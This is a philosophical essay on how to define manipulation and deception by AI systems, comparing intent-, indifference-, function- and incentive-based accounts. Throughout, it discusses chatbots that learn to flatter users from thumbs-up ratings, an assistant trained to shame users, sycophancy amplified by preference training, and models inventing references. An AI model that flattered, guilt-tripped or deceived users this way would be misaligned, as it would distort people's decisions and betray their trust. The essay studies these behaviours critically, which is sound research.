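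In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Berger makes a related objection to Tarsney's account of deception. He argues that it includes simple, less dangerous cases without distinguishing them from strategic deception, in which a system misleads someone because of what it wants and believes, in a thin sense of those words. A definition that covers both also gives researchers little idea of what to look for inside a model. Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, requires a little more than a bad effect, since a system capable of deception must be able to produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. Berger thinks this is still too weak because Dung counts a system as having goals whenever describing it that way is useful.

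Whether a bad effect is enough depends on what the definition of manipulation is for. A harmful hallucination and a harmful lie may deserve the same attention if the goal is to protect people from bad advice. But judging whether a model is likely to mislead people again when the circumstances change requires knowing why it misled them.

### Mud and strangers

Pepp and colleagues describe cases in which something has a bad effect on someone's reasoning but clearly doesn't manipulate them. Jane, who is superstitious about cracks in the pavement, mistakes a streak of mud for a crack and avoids it. Daniel sees a stranger who happens to look like his former partner, and the resemblance sets off a craving for drink. Jane has a false belief and acts on a superstition, and Daniel has a desire he would be better off without. If making someone fall short of an ideal in these ways were enough for manipulation,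 the mud would have manipulated Jane and the stranger would have manipulated Daniel.

Barnhill's condition about self-interest doesn't rule out these cases. Jane benefits by keeping her shoes clean, but superstition typically isn't in people's interest, and Daniel's craving obviously isn't in his. Wood's account has the same problem if bypassing someone's reasoning is enough for manipulation.

A defender could accept that the mud manipulated Jane. Wood already allows manipulation without a manipulator, and mud is only a more extreme case. But then the weather and an empty stomach manipulate people all the time, and a user who complains that an app manipulated her is saying no more than Jane could say about the mud. Jongepier and Klenk make a similar point about definitions based only on how people end up. People can act against their own interests for many reasons, including coercion, so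 we can't tell from the result alone whether they were manipulated.

In a later chapter, published in Jongepier and Klenk's book, Barnhill suggests worrying less about definitions. When people call an influence manipulative, she thinks we should find out which feature of it bothers them and then ask whether that feature is a problem. This advice is sensible for someone who has to decide what to do about a recommender, but it doesn't support the effect-based definition, because someone who follows it no longer needs a definition.

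Another reply is to restrict the account to statements, as Tarsney's definition does. This would exclude the mud and the stranger, since neither case involves a statement. But there are similar cases that do. Suppose some workers repair a bridge and forget to remove the "Bridge closed" sign. Drivers take a long detour that they would never endorse if they knew the bridge was open. The sign misled them without manipulating them.

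One could restrict the account further, to statements by AI systems. This is a reasonable rule about AI, for the reasons Tarsney gives, but it seems arbitrary as an explanation of what manipulation is. If a chatbot found the sign's message in an old traffic report and passed it on, the drivers would take the same detour for the same bad reason, and it's hard to see why the chatbot would have manipulated them when the sign didn't.

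The remaining option is to add a condition about why the influence occurs. The mud would have been on the pavement whether or not Jane took it for a crack, and the stranger would have walked past Daniel whoever he looked like. But the recommender showed people those videos because similar ones had kept people watching, and the chatbot flattered Priya partly because earlier users had liked flattery. An intention is one kind of explanation that separates these cases from the mud, but there may be others. Klenk proposes indifference instead, and Pepp and colleagues propose a function.

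## Is indifference to a person's reasons enough?

Janice's father told her all weekend that her parents would be sick with fear if she went on holiday, until she cancelled. If asked why he chose those words, he might say that Janice hadn't realised how worried they would be and he wanted her to take it into account. Or he might admit that he kept saying it because it was working. Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, thinks the second answer would make the father a manipulator, even if he didn't intend to mislead Janice and she ended up no worse off. Klenk looks only at why the father used this method of influencing her.

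### From "careless" to "indifferent"

Klenk has used three words for this idea. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2021) defines manipulative action by two conditions. Someone aims to manipulate a person if and only if:

- he aims for her to do, think or feel something through some method, and
- he disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have to do, think or feel it.

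A typical manipulator thinks, though not necessarily consciously, something like "I want you to do this, and I'll use this method whether or not it shows you a reason to." The second condition is about the method, not whether good reasons exist. A father may know that his toddler has good reason to put on a coat, and still get the coat on by turning it into a game. Klenk counts this as manipulative but suspects it is often permissible.

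Klenk explains in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that a method reveals reasons if it makes a person more likely to do what her reasons support because she recognises those reasons. An argument can do this, but so can a picture or a show of emotion. Photographs of diseased lungs on cigarette packets therefore needn't be manipulative if health officials chose them to help smokers grasp a danger they knew only as a statistic. The same photographs would be manipulative if the officials chose them only because they cut sales.

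In the same paper, Klenk calls manipulation "negligent" and gives two tests that an honest influencer has to pass. The influencer would have chosen a different method if this one hadn't revealed reasons, and the method must in fact reveal reasons. Anyone who fails either test is manipulating. The second test causes trouble because it implies that a teacher is manipulating her class if she sincerely tries to explain a proof but does it so badly that nobody can follow, since her explanation reveals no reasons.

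The latest version, in Klenk's (2024) *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, avoids this. To count as manipulative, an influence must still aim at some effect, but the second condition is now that the goal of revealing reasons to the person doesn't explain why the influencer used that method. The bad teacher isn't manipulating anyone, because that goal does explain what she said. The new wording is also easier to apply to machines, since "disregarding" something sounds like a state of mind, while an explanation can be missing whether or not the influencer has a mind.

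In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) explains that he gave up the word "careless" because it made readers think of lazy people, when many manipulators plan with great care. The old vocabulary was awkward for someone like Iago, whom Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, had to describe as scheming and highly deliberate, yet "utterly negligent" about Othello's reasons. "Negligent" has the further drawback that we usually apply it only to people who had a duty to take care, and it's doubtful that software has any duties.

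### Guilt trips in plain sight

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum think that manipulation has to be hidden, but Janice's father hides nothing. Klenk adds that even if Janice knew exactly why he was putting on the show, and even if he admitted it, she would probably still give in. His digital example is Zaire, an expert in online advertising who doesn't plan to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why she is seeing them and does her best to ignore them, but begins to doubt her decision anyway.

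Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, a victim can stop it from being manipulation by noticing it. On that view, a car salesman who appeals to a buyer's pride has only attempted to manipulate her if she sees through him. This isn't obviously absurd, since fooling someone also depends on their not noticing. Klenk's practical worry is stronger. If noticing manipulation is enough to end it, governments may teach the public to spot it and do nothing about the manipulators.

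The indifference account applies whether or not the influence is visible. It can also explain what is wrong with a guilt trip that mentions a real reason. Janice's parents may really be frightened, and she might want to consider that, but telling her once would have been enough. By Sunday evening her father is repeating it because the guilt is building up. The account also covers the child who sulks because sulking gets her what she wants, whom Noggle has to excuse if she sincerely thinks her wishes matter more than other people's.

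*Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) tries to combine hiddenness and carelessness in one account. If that account still requires the influence to be hidden, it can't explain guilt trips like this one.

### A health assistant and a flattering chatbot

Klenk imagines a health assistant built on generative AI that checks a user's recent purchases and tells him, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." Klenk argues that we can't tell from the words alone whether a message like this is manipulative. "You promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or of a harmless conversation. A filter that searched chatbots' replies for emotional language would therefore miss some manipulation and block some innocent remarks.

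To classify the remark about the meal, we need to know how the assistant came to make it. Suppose the firm trained the assistant on whether users ordered fewer takeaways the following week, and messages that shamed people reduced orders more than messages about salt. The assistant is then aiming at an effect, and it uses shame because shame works. On Klenk's account this is manipulative even if the user becomes healthier and is grateful. Tarsney's test might not count it as manipulative, because the user might well endorse eating less takeaway food if he were fully informed.

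We usually won't know this much about a system's training. As a first idea, Klenk suggests comparing the system's reply with the one it would have given this user if it had aimed to reveal reasons. That might have been "This meal contains more salt than your doctor recommends for a whole day." If the two replies differed, that would be a sign of indifference but not proof, because an assistant trying to convey how serious the problem is might also choose its words badly. Klenk leaves open whether it would be wrong to manipulate people who had knowingly signed up for an assistant that works this way.

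The chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings seems easier to classify. Earlier users had liked being flattered, so it told Priya that her candle shop was an inspired idea. This is manipulative on Klenk's account whether or not the shop is a good idea. It is still manipulative if a year of flattery has changed Priya's judgement, the case that Tarsney's test struggled with.

But people also press the thumbs-up button when an answer is clear and correct. Training then reinforces the chatbot's sound explanations for the same reason as its flattery, because users approve of them. The explanations resemble the arguments of Klenk's politician, whom he calls manipulative for defending the environment only because it wins votes. If we treat the chatbot the same way, everything it says to please users is manipulative, including its best advice. Klenk himself warns that his criterion might make generative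 AI systems "necessarily manipulative", which would not help anyone separate legitimate uses from illegitimate ones.

Klenk treated this largely as a problem for the future. He wrote in 2024 that applications like ChatGPT couldn't yet adjust their output to pursue any goal except predicting text. That claim was too strong even then, since the same article describes how developers train models on people's rankings of the models' answers.

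### When would reasons explain a chatbot's words?

In 2021, Klenk suspected that machines might be unable in principle to avoid manipulation. He argued that most of them couldn't understand causation, let alone what it is for one thing to be a reason for another, so they could hardly aim to reveal reasons. Language models have weakened this argument. A chatbot can list the considerations against opening a candle shop and explain which should matter most to someone with a year's savings. But being able to list considerations, as the politician also can, doesn't show that those considerations explain what the chatbot says.

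Klenk's way of testing people is to ask what they would have done if their method hadn't revealed any reasons. He applies it to Headspace, a meditation app that sends its users notifications called "Mindful Moments". Would the designers have chosen these messages even if they hadn't shown users any reason to be mindful? If so, the messages are manipulative. (Klenk's article gives "no" as the incriminating answer, but his own definition requires "yes".)

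We can only guess at the answer for designers, but we can test a chatbot. A researcher could present Priya's plan many times, varying the rent, the local demand for candles and the size of her savings while keeping her hopeful tone the same. If the chatbot praised every version equally, the facts that bear on her decision wouldn't explain the praise. The researcher could then hold those facts constant and vary how much Priya seemed to want a yes. If the praise increased with her hopes, her likely approval would explain it better.

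If a chatbot's advice to Priya changed with the facts rather than with her mood, we would have much better grounds for saying that it was showing her reasons. It might still be like the politician, though, if users like her happened to approve of accurate advice. Cases where the accurate answer is unpopular would therefore be the most informative.

Developers could also base rewards on whether users who read a reply can state the most important considerations on each side, instead of whether they liked it. The model would still learn whatever raised its score, but the score would depend on whether people had come to see their reasons. This seems the most plausible way for a model trained by reward to meet Klenk's standard, and it wouldn't require the model to care about anyone.

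### Is it just bullshit?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" as a technical term for what people say when they don't care whether it is true. Liars pay attention to the truth because they want to lead people away from it. Klenk thinks manipulation is more like bullshit than like lying. In his 2024 article, he describes bullshit as one kind of manipulation and suggests we can understand generative AI systems as bullshitters.

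Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater defend a similar claim in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They argue that chatbots produce text without concern for its truth. They distinguish hard bullshit, which is intended to mislead the audience about what the speaker is trying to do, from soft bullshit, which involves no such intention. They think that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, and that whether it produces the hard kind depends on whether it can have intentions.

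Neither soft nor hard bullshit is the same as manipulation as Klenk defines it. A model that has only learned to continue text may produce soft bullshit, but it doesn't aim to affect its readers, so it doesn't meet his first condition. This is a problem for his claim that all bullshit is manipulation. Hard bullshit requires the speaker to conceal something, which Klenk doesn't require of manipulators.

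It's also possible to care about the truth and be indifferent to people's reasons. The health assistant could cite only true statistics about heart disease and choose the ones that frighten the user most. Developers who reward a chatbot for correct answers give it something like a concern for truth. That makes "bullshit" a less accurate description of its output, but it doesn't necessarily make the chatbot less manipulative.

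### Dressing for an interview

Klenk agrees with Noggle that dressing up for a job interview isn't manipulation, but the example is awkward for his own account. An applicant wears a suit to make a good impression, not to reveal reasons for hiring her, and she would wear it even if it revealed nothing about how well she would do the job. One could reply that the suit shows she takes the job seriously, which is a reason to hire her. But most applicants would wear whatever worked, and Klenk calls that attitude indifference.

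Klenk considered a similar objection in 2021. He conceded that his definition makes a great many sales manipulative, because sellers don't usually aim to reveal buyers' reasons. It may even make some coercion a form of manipulation. He didn't think this was necessarily a problem, because he didn't want "manipulative" to imply that anything was wrong. This reply is consistent, but it makes "manipulative" a much less useful word. If wearing a suit to an interview is manipulative, telling a firm that its chatbot manipulates people is only a weak criticism. The reply also fits badly with his 2024 article, where he calls manipulation morally dubious and criticises a definition by Kenton and colleagues for covering too much.

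Klenk's earlier work suggests a better reply, that manipulation is wrong when the norms of the situation call for persuasion instead. Interviewers expect applicants to dress up, but someone who asks whether to resign from her job expects advice based on her circumstances, not on what she would like to hear. This view sensibly permits the applicant's influence and condemns the chatbot's. But since the applicant and the chatbot are equally indifferent to the other person's reasons, the norms now distinguish harmless influence from the objectionable kind.

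Ulrik Franke raises a different worry, about freedom, in *Algorithmic Transparency, Manipulation, and Two Concepts of Liberty* (2024). Franke discusses Klenk's claim that a firm can manipulate people even by telling them how an algorithm works, if the firm is indifferent to whether this helps them decide well. Franke connects the debate with positive liberty, roughly the idea that people are free when they act on their true interests. The traditional fear about this idea is that someone else will claim to know your true interests and use that claim to push you around.

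Klenk (2024), in *Liberty, Manipulation, and Algorithmic Transparency*, replies that his view isn't aligned with positive liberty, and that even if it were, it wouldn't carry the risk people associate with positive liberty. He also notes that Franke thinks we may need to be more cautious about a rival view, on which manipulators exploit people's vulnerabilities. Klenk's denial is plausible to the extent that showing someone her reasons leaves her free to ignore them. But developers who wanted to train a chatbot to reveal reasons would need some view of what counts as a reason for its users. Klenk acknowledges that he still has to say more precisely what revealing reasons involves.

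### Rocks and alarm clocks

Pepp and colleagues point out that a rock shows no concern for anyone either. Baron thinks a manipulator has too little concern for another person, which seems to imply that the manipulator had a duty to show more. People have such duties and rocks don't, but it's unclear whether a recommender system does.

Klenk can exclude the rock without mentioning duties. A rock that blocks a path makes walkers turn back, but it has no goal, so it fails his first condition. He also wants some software to meet this condition, so he says that a goal needn't involve an intention. Animals have goals, and so do automated systems and even simple artefacts, because they have functions. He argues in *Rethinking Manipulation* that a website that makes it exhausting to cancel a subscription has the function of keeping subscribers, even if nobody at the company intended this.

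On this reading, an alarm clock seems manipulative. Its function is to wake people, and it buzzes because buzzing works, not because buzzing reveals any reason to get up. The owner's consent in setting it doesn't explain why it isn't manipulative, because the clock also doesn't manipulate a teenager whose mother set it without his consent. To exclude the clock, Klenk would probably have to say that indifference counts only where people are entitled to something better, which would bring back the question about duties.

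Klenk's account of being manipulated, unlike his account of acting manipulatively, does involve an entitlement. He holds that a person's behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. Othello kills his wife because Iago wronged him. If Othello had come to suspect her after a bad dream, his behaviour would have been tragic but not manipulated. If Iago had been a cyborg, what happened to Othello would have been the same. Klenk concludes that technology can manipulate people whether or not it is an agent, because it can bring about injustices. His account excludes the alarm clock and the mud on Jane's pavement, because neither wronged anyone. But it also means that the recommender's indifference to its viewers' reasons isn't enough to show that they were manipulated. We would also need to show that they were entitled to a system that took those reasons into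 account.

Another question is where the software's goal comes from. One answer is that artefacts get their functions from their makers' plans. That may explain the recommender's goal, if the company wanted people to keep watching and left the method to the software. But suppose the chatbot's maker collected ratings only to find out which answers were useful. Nobody planned to influence users, but the chatbot learned to flatter them anyway. If the flattery has a goal, that goal must come from training, which reinforced the flattery because users approved of it. Klenk's account can cover this case only if training can give a behaviour a function that nobody planned.

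## Can training give a system a manipulative function?

The chatbot flatters people because flattery pleased earlier users, even if its maker wanted something else from the ratings. Pepp and colleagues think this kind of explanation can replace intention in a definition of manipulation. They set two conditions in a piece for Cardiff University. The behaviour must tend to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and this tendency must be part of why the behaviour exists.

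Graff quotes a more exact version of the second condition from their 2022 chapter. X's influence on Y is manipulation only if X's behaviour occurs partly because it tends to have that kind of influence "on Y or on other entities relevantly like Y". The condition has to include other entities because the chatbot replied to Priya before the reply affected her, so its effect on her can't explain why it was given, but the effect of similar replies on earlier users can. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. A teacher may keep using an example because it convinces her pupils, but she isn't manipulating them if it convinces them by helping them think.

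The condition excludes the mud and the stranger, since neither was there because of its effect on Jane or Daniel. It also excludes Brandon, because he would have sent Alice the same message at the same moment even if she had been in a good mood. In Graff's other version of that story, a social network called Sharely shows Alice photographs of her friends at parties, followed by an advertisement, and she buys concert tickets. Sharely's software has learned that users like Alice often click on these advertisements after seeing such photographs, especially in the evening. So the photographs' effect on people like her helps to explain why she sees them.

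The video recommender meets the condition in the same way, because propaganda kept earlier viewers watching longer than they would rationally have chosen to. The chatbot that gave the wrong opening hours for a museum doesn't meet it, because misleading visitors played no part in why it gave that answer, even though the answer counts as manipulative under Tarsney's test.

### Functions without a designer

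Philosophers of biology developed a similar idea to explain what organs are for. The heart's function is to pump blood, though nobody designed it. The heart also makes a thumping noise, which is useful to doctors but isn't its function. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Pumping blood is the heart's function because it explains why animals have hearts, which the noise does not.

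Christopher Boorse replied with a counterexample. A hose in a laboratory springs a leak, and the escaping gas knocks out the scientist before he can mend it. The leak persists because it releases gas, but releasing gas isn't its function. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoid this problem by requiring a history of selection. For Neander, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Millikan's theory also covers words, customs and other things that people copy because of what earlier copies did. The leak was not selected or copied for its effects, so it has no function under either theory.

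On these theories, something can have a function that it rarely performs. The function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, even though almost all of them fail to do so. A chatbot's flattery could likewise have the function of winning approval even if it irritates a particular user.

Pepp and colleagues' condition is closer to Wright's formula than to Millikan's theory, so it may have trouble with cases like the leak. A faulty update might, for example, make a customer-service chatbot so soothing that customers forget to complain, so the firm never finds the fault. The chatbot stays soothing because of the effect this has on customers, but no training favoured it. If this isn't manipulation, Pepp and colleagues should require that selection be part of the explanation for the behaviour.

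### How training resembles natural selection

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that learning from reward has a deep formal connection with natural selection. In a simple model of such learning, a system picks responses at random, with each response's weight setting its probability. When a response succeeds, its weight increases in proportion to its success. The same model can describe a population in which each individual always gives one fixed response. Each weight is then the share of the population that gives that response, and success is the number of offspring. Successful responses come to dominate the population as they do the learner's choices.

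Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that later training can give a model a new function. Play-Doh, for example, was originally a wallpaper cleaner. After children began to play with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. People use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its makers designed it to displace water and don't seem to have changed the basic product to make it lubricate better, so lubrication is a use of WD-40 and not its function. Language models are more like Play-Doh, because after they learn to predict text, developers train them further to satisfy users or to sound agreeable.

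Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière use a similar argument in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) to explain how a model's words could be about the world. They argue that when raters reward true statements, the model acquires the function of making them. By the same reasoning, a model whose raters reward flattery acquires the function of pleasing them.

Training also differs from natural selection because developers choose what to reward, which makes it more like breeding. But breeders don't plan every trait they get. Someone who breeds only the fastest greyhounds will end up with dogs that have large hearts, even if he has never thought about hearts, because large hearts make dogs fast. A firm that rewards a system for winning approval can get flattery in the same way.

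Another difference is that training doesn't need a population. Developers repeatedly adjust one set of numbers, which produces all of the model's replies, so rewarding flattery about business plans may make the model flatter people about their poems, even if nobody has rated a reply about a poem. We then have to decide whether people who show the model their poems are "relevantly like" people who show it their business plans.

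Mutations occur whether or not they are useful, while a training procedure calculates which small changes to a model's parameters should raise its score. But a model that learns from reward must produce replies before anyone can score them, so the effect of those replies on people can influence which ones become common.

### A flattery calculation

An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a chatbot is at first equally likely to give people like Priya a flattering reply or a candid one. Users approve of 70 per cent of the flattering replies and 55 per cent of the candid ones. Each round of training multiplies the probability of each kind of reply by its approval rate, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

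After one round, flattery has 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35 and candour has 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275. Flattery's new share is 0.35 / 0.625, or 56 per cent. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Rounds of training | Flattering replies | Candid replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 56% | 44% |
| 5 | 77% | 23% |
| 10 | 92% | 8% |
| 20 | 99% | 1% |

Most users who got a candid reply approved of it. Candour still almost disappears, because each round multiplies the odds of flattery by 0.70 / 0.55, or about 1.27.

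If *p* is flattery's current share, one round changes it by *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference between the approval rates, divided by the average approval rate. In the first round this is 0.25 × 0.15 / 0.625 = 0.06, the six percentage points in the table. Biologists use the same equation for the spread of a gene in a simple population. If only 1 per cent of replies had been flattering at the start, the first round would have added about 0.3 percentage points, and if none had been, selection would never have produced any flattery.

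Developers don't train chatbots with this exact rule. A common method rewards a model for replies that raters will probably like and penalises it for moving too far from its starting point. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains that, in the ideal result, each reply's probability is its starting probability multiplied by e^(β*r*), then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Here *r* is the reward and β is how strongly training pushes towards high rewards. If *r* is the logarithm of the approval rate, setting β to 10 gives the same 92 per cent as ten rounds in the table. Shapira and colleagues conclude that this kind of optimisation can amplify a bias but can't create one.

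### Why did users approve?

The numbers in the table would be the same whatever made users approve. Perhaps praise feels good, and people enjoying it stop thinking about what could go wrong with their plan. If so, flattery spreads because it bypasses their reasoning, and it meets the condition Pepp and colleagues set.

But perhaps the flattering replies also happen to end with a list of practical steps, and users like the list. The praise then spreads only because it comes with the list. The firm could check this by testing the two separately. If users are responding to the list, replies with the list and no praise should still get 70 per cent approval.

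Praise might also calm nervous users enough for them to read about the risks, which the flattering reply mentions too, and they might be grateful for this. The praise would then be there because of its effect on users, but it wouldn't be manipulative, because that effect helps them reason.

Even in the first case, one could object that training selected flattery only because it won approval. The system records a thumbs-up, but the score doesn't show whether the flattery bypassed anyone's reasoning. Philosophers have a similar dispute about toads, which snap at small, dark, moving things. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the usual explanation, that toads with the relevant brain states were better at hunting flies. But one could equally say that natural selection favoured detecting small dark things, which were usually flies.

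The best reply is that selection can favour every link in a causal chain. Toads that detected small dark things caught flies, and so survived. In the first case, flattery earned its reward by stopping users from thinking about the risks, which led them to approve. Stopping them is therefore part of why the flattery is there. In the list case, praise may also have stopped some users from thinking, but this was a side effect because it did not affect their ratings.

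This reply makes manipulation harder to prove, because showing that ratings favoured flattery isn't enough. A researcher might ask users afterwards what could go wrong with their plans. If praised users named fewer risks than the others, and those who named the fewest gave the highest ratings, the first explanation would look more likely. The third explanation would look more likely if praised users named more risks than the others.

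### Deception in fireflies and chatbots

Biologists already describe deception without mentioning intentions. Female *Photuris* fireflies copy the flashes that females of other firefly species use to answer males. When a male flies over to mate, the *Photuris* female eats him. We can call this deception without knowing whether she means to mislead him, because the flashing evolved by bringing her ancestors meals.

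In *Animal Signals* (2003), John Maynard Smith and David Harper define a signal as something that changes the behaviour of other organisms and that evolved because of that effect. The second condition is much like that of Pepp and colleagues. The carbon dioxide in your breath attracts mosquitoes, but that isn't why you breathe out, so biologists call it a cue rather than a signal. The face that made Daniel want a drink was also a cue.

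*AI Deception* (2025), a survey led by researchers at Peking University, bases its definition on this work. Under this definition, a system's signal is deceptive if the person who receives it forms a belief that doesn't match the system's, acts reasonably on that belief, and by doing so benefits or could benefit the system. The definition is meant to avoid assumptions about the system's mind, but its wording requires the system to have beliefs. Elsewhere the survey refers simply to false beliefs, which works better.

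It is also unclear what would benefit a chatbot. A firefly gains food and offspring, while a chatbot gains reward, which is a benefit only in the sense that it makes the rewarded behaviour more common. But that may be enough to give the behaviour a selected function.

The survey illustrates the difference between deception and error with the example of invented academic references. A model that makes up a reference because it can't find a real one has made a mistake, even if the user is impressed. The survey treats such inventions as deception if they become more likely the more benefit they bring, recur in similar situations, and affect what people believe and do. Researchers can check for all three signs without knowing what the model intends. The first is very close to the explanatory condition, so under this definition, unlike Tarsney's, not every harmful hallucination is deception.

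According to the survey itself, the basic biological definition fits a single bluff better than deception that adapts to its victim over a long exchange. The definition also covers only some of what people call manipulation. For example, Janice's father may not have given her any false beliefs when he made her feel guilty about her holiday.

### Manipulation copied from text

A model can also pick up manipulative behaviour that no reward has favoured. Suppose a model trained only to continue text tells a user who wants to stop chatting, "After everything I've done for you, you're just going to leave?" Training made such lines more likely because they matched the training text, not because of their effect on users. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the immediate function of such a model is plainly to predict the next piece of text. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024)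 likewise finds it difficult to identify a function involving the world outside the text at this stage of training.

One reply is that some of the lines are in the training text because they worked on people. A chain letter that threatens bad luck to anyone who doesn't forward it is common because it frightened earlier readers into forwarding it. If a model reproduces the letter, that effect on earlier readers is part of the explanation. The same may be true of some guilt trips, since people repeat lines that work and novelists copy how people talk. But this reply doesn't cover cases like Iago's speeches, which are in the training text because people admire Shakespeare, not because the speeches deceive readers.

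Later training can also give copied behaviour a new function, as happened with Play-Doh. If users' ratings make the guilt trip more common, or would have removed it if users had disliked it, its effect on users helps explain why it persists. If the developers merely failed to remove it, the guilt trip is more like WD-40's usefulness as a lubricant.

Yang and colleagues found that sycophancy was almost as high before preference training as after it, so approval during that training can't explain where most of the sycophancy came from in the models they studied, though it may help explain why it survived. When training explains neither where a behavior came from nor why it survived, Pepp and colleagues have to say that the model isn't manipulating anyone. That is a weakness of their view, because the user who wants to leave feels just as guilty whether or not training explains the behavior.

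### Systems without a history

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating an exact duplicate of him by chance. The duplicate's heart pumps blood, but no earlier hearts explain why it is there, so it has no function on Millikan's and Neander's theories. An engineer could in principle also fill a model with random numbers and happen to get an exact duplicate of the flattering chatbot. Both chatbots would tell Priya the same thing, but only the original would be manipulating her, because the effects of flattery on earlier users wouldn't explain what the duplicate said.

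Pepp and colleagues could accept this. When a firm copies a trained model to another computer, the copy keeps the original's history, because that history explains why the copy is as it is. The random duplicate has no such connection to the original, and its first flattering reply is as much an accident as the mud. The duplicate is still just as dangerous, because danger depends on what a system will do and not on where it came from. Someone deciding whether to release a new system would need to look ahead, for example at what further training would reward.

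The duplicate might soon acquire a history. Its owners could train it on ratings, or keep it and discard other models because users liked its praise. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model can even acquire temporary functions from examples in a prompt, without changing its weights. Perhaps something similar could happen in conversation. If the duplicate praised Priya more each time she responded warmly, the effect of its earlier praise on her would help explain its later praise.

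### Can anyone find the explanation?

Graff thinks the condition is a step in the right direction but often hard to apply, because nobody can explain why a complex neural network produced a particular output. He doesn't want a company to escape criticism just because it can't explain its own software.

This objection confuses two kinds of explanation. One describes how the network calculated a reply, which researchers often can't explain. The other describes why training gave the network a habit of producing such replies. Biologists can explain the *Photuris* female's flashes by how they helped her ancestors, without tracing the nerves that produce them, and researchers can sometimes explain a chatbot's habits in the same way.

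Shapira and colleagues did something like this for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. They studied publicly available reward models, which are programs trained to predict which replies raters will prefer. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer or wrongly challenged the model's first answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The researchers then had a language model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made agreement more common on questions where the scores had favoured it, and rarer where they had favoured correction. The researchers could therefore use the scores to predict whether selection would increase or reduce agreement,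 without looking inside the model that wrote the replies.

These scores don't show why raters prefer agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may like replies that seem supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief. Raters may instead share the belief and approve of the reply because they think it is right. Many raters are also judging answers to other people's questions, so a reply that pleases them may not have the same effect on the user. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers, but they haven't tested this.

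Outsiders would usually need access to a company's ratings and reward models to do this kind of work, so Graff's objection is still serious for regulators. He proposes asking instead whether an influence predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and whether the influencer could have refrained. He compares this to asbestos, where we can blame whoever exposed people to it without knowing whether it caused anyone's cancer. A regulator could use this test without explaining any particular output. But the test doesn't settle whether anyone has been manipulated, which Graff deliberately leaves open.

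## When does a training objective reward influence over people?

If a duplicate of the flattering chatbot came about by chance, nothing in its past would explain why it flatters people. Its owners could still ask whether training it on users' thumbs-up ratings would reward flattery. It probably would, because flattery would tend to raise the chatbot's score. Researchers in machine learning safety often approach manipulation this way, by looking at how developers plan to train a system and working out which kinds of influence over people would earn it a higher score.

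### Benefit without intent

An early definition of this kind came from DeepMind. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, call a language model's message manipulative if the person who receives it responds in a way that benefits the model, for at least one of these reasons:

- The message bypassed her rational deliberation.
- It left her in a faulty mental state, for example with a false belief or an unsuitable emotion.
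- It put her under pressure, because the model would impose some cost on her for not doing what it says.

Philosophers have proposed each of these as an account of manipulation. Kenton and colleagues accept any of them, but also require that the model benefit from the person's response. A model benefits when the response raises its reward, or lowers its error, on the objective its developers chose.

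This definition of manipulation doesn't require intention, because it is hard to tell whether existing systems have any, and it may be just as hard with future ones. Instead, it separates manipulation from error by whether the influence benefits the system. The wrong answer about the museum's opening hours was an error because the user's wasted trip didn't raise the chatbot's score, whereas Priya's thumbs-up for flattery does. Developers can't prevent every error, but they choose the objective, so they can change what benefits the system.

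This condition is weaker than the one Pepp and colleagues set, because the benefit needn't explain why the model produced the message. Kenton and colleagues would have to call an untrained model's random output manipulative if it happened to frighten a rater into approving of it.

Kenton and colleagues admit that their definition is broad. A joke or a plot twist may work by making the audience briefly believe something false, so a chatbot that users reward for such jokes and stories meets the definition. They suggest that some of these cases might not count if the chatbot makes clear that it is entertaining people. For safety purposes, though, they would rather include harmless cases than miss harmful ones. This is a good reason to use a broad definition when checking a system, but meeting that definition is not enough to justify an accusation of manipulation.

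The definition is also too narrow, because it leaves out manipulation learned by imitation. A model trained only to continue text may copy a guilt trip from a novel, but keeping a user in the conversation doesn't reduce its error at predicting text, so the objective doesn't reward the influence. Carroll and colleagues use imitation to argue that researchers must look at the whole training set-up, including the data, and not only the objective.

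### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues describe four axes on which definitions of manipulation by AI can differ: whether training gave the system an incentive to influence people, whether the system intends to do so, how unaware people are of the influence, and whether it harms them. They don't propose a single definition.

Covertness and harm are both hard to measure. A viewer may not know how a recommender ranks videos, how engineers trained it, or even that it is operating, and it's unclear which kind of ignorance would make its influence covert. To judge harm, it's better to compare the viewer with how she would have changed without the recommender. Comparing her with how she was before she used the app doesn't work, because people change anyway and a good news service should change what its readers believe. But "without the recommender" could mean seeing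 posts in order of date, using a competitor's app, or using no app at all.

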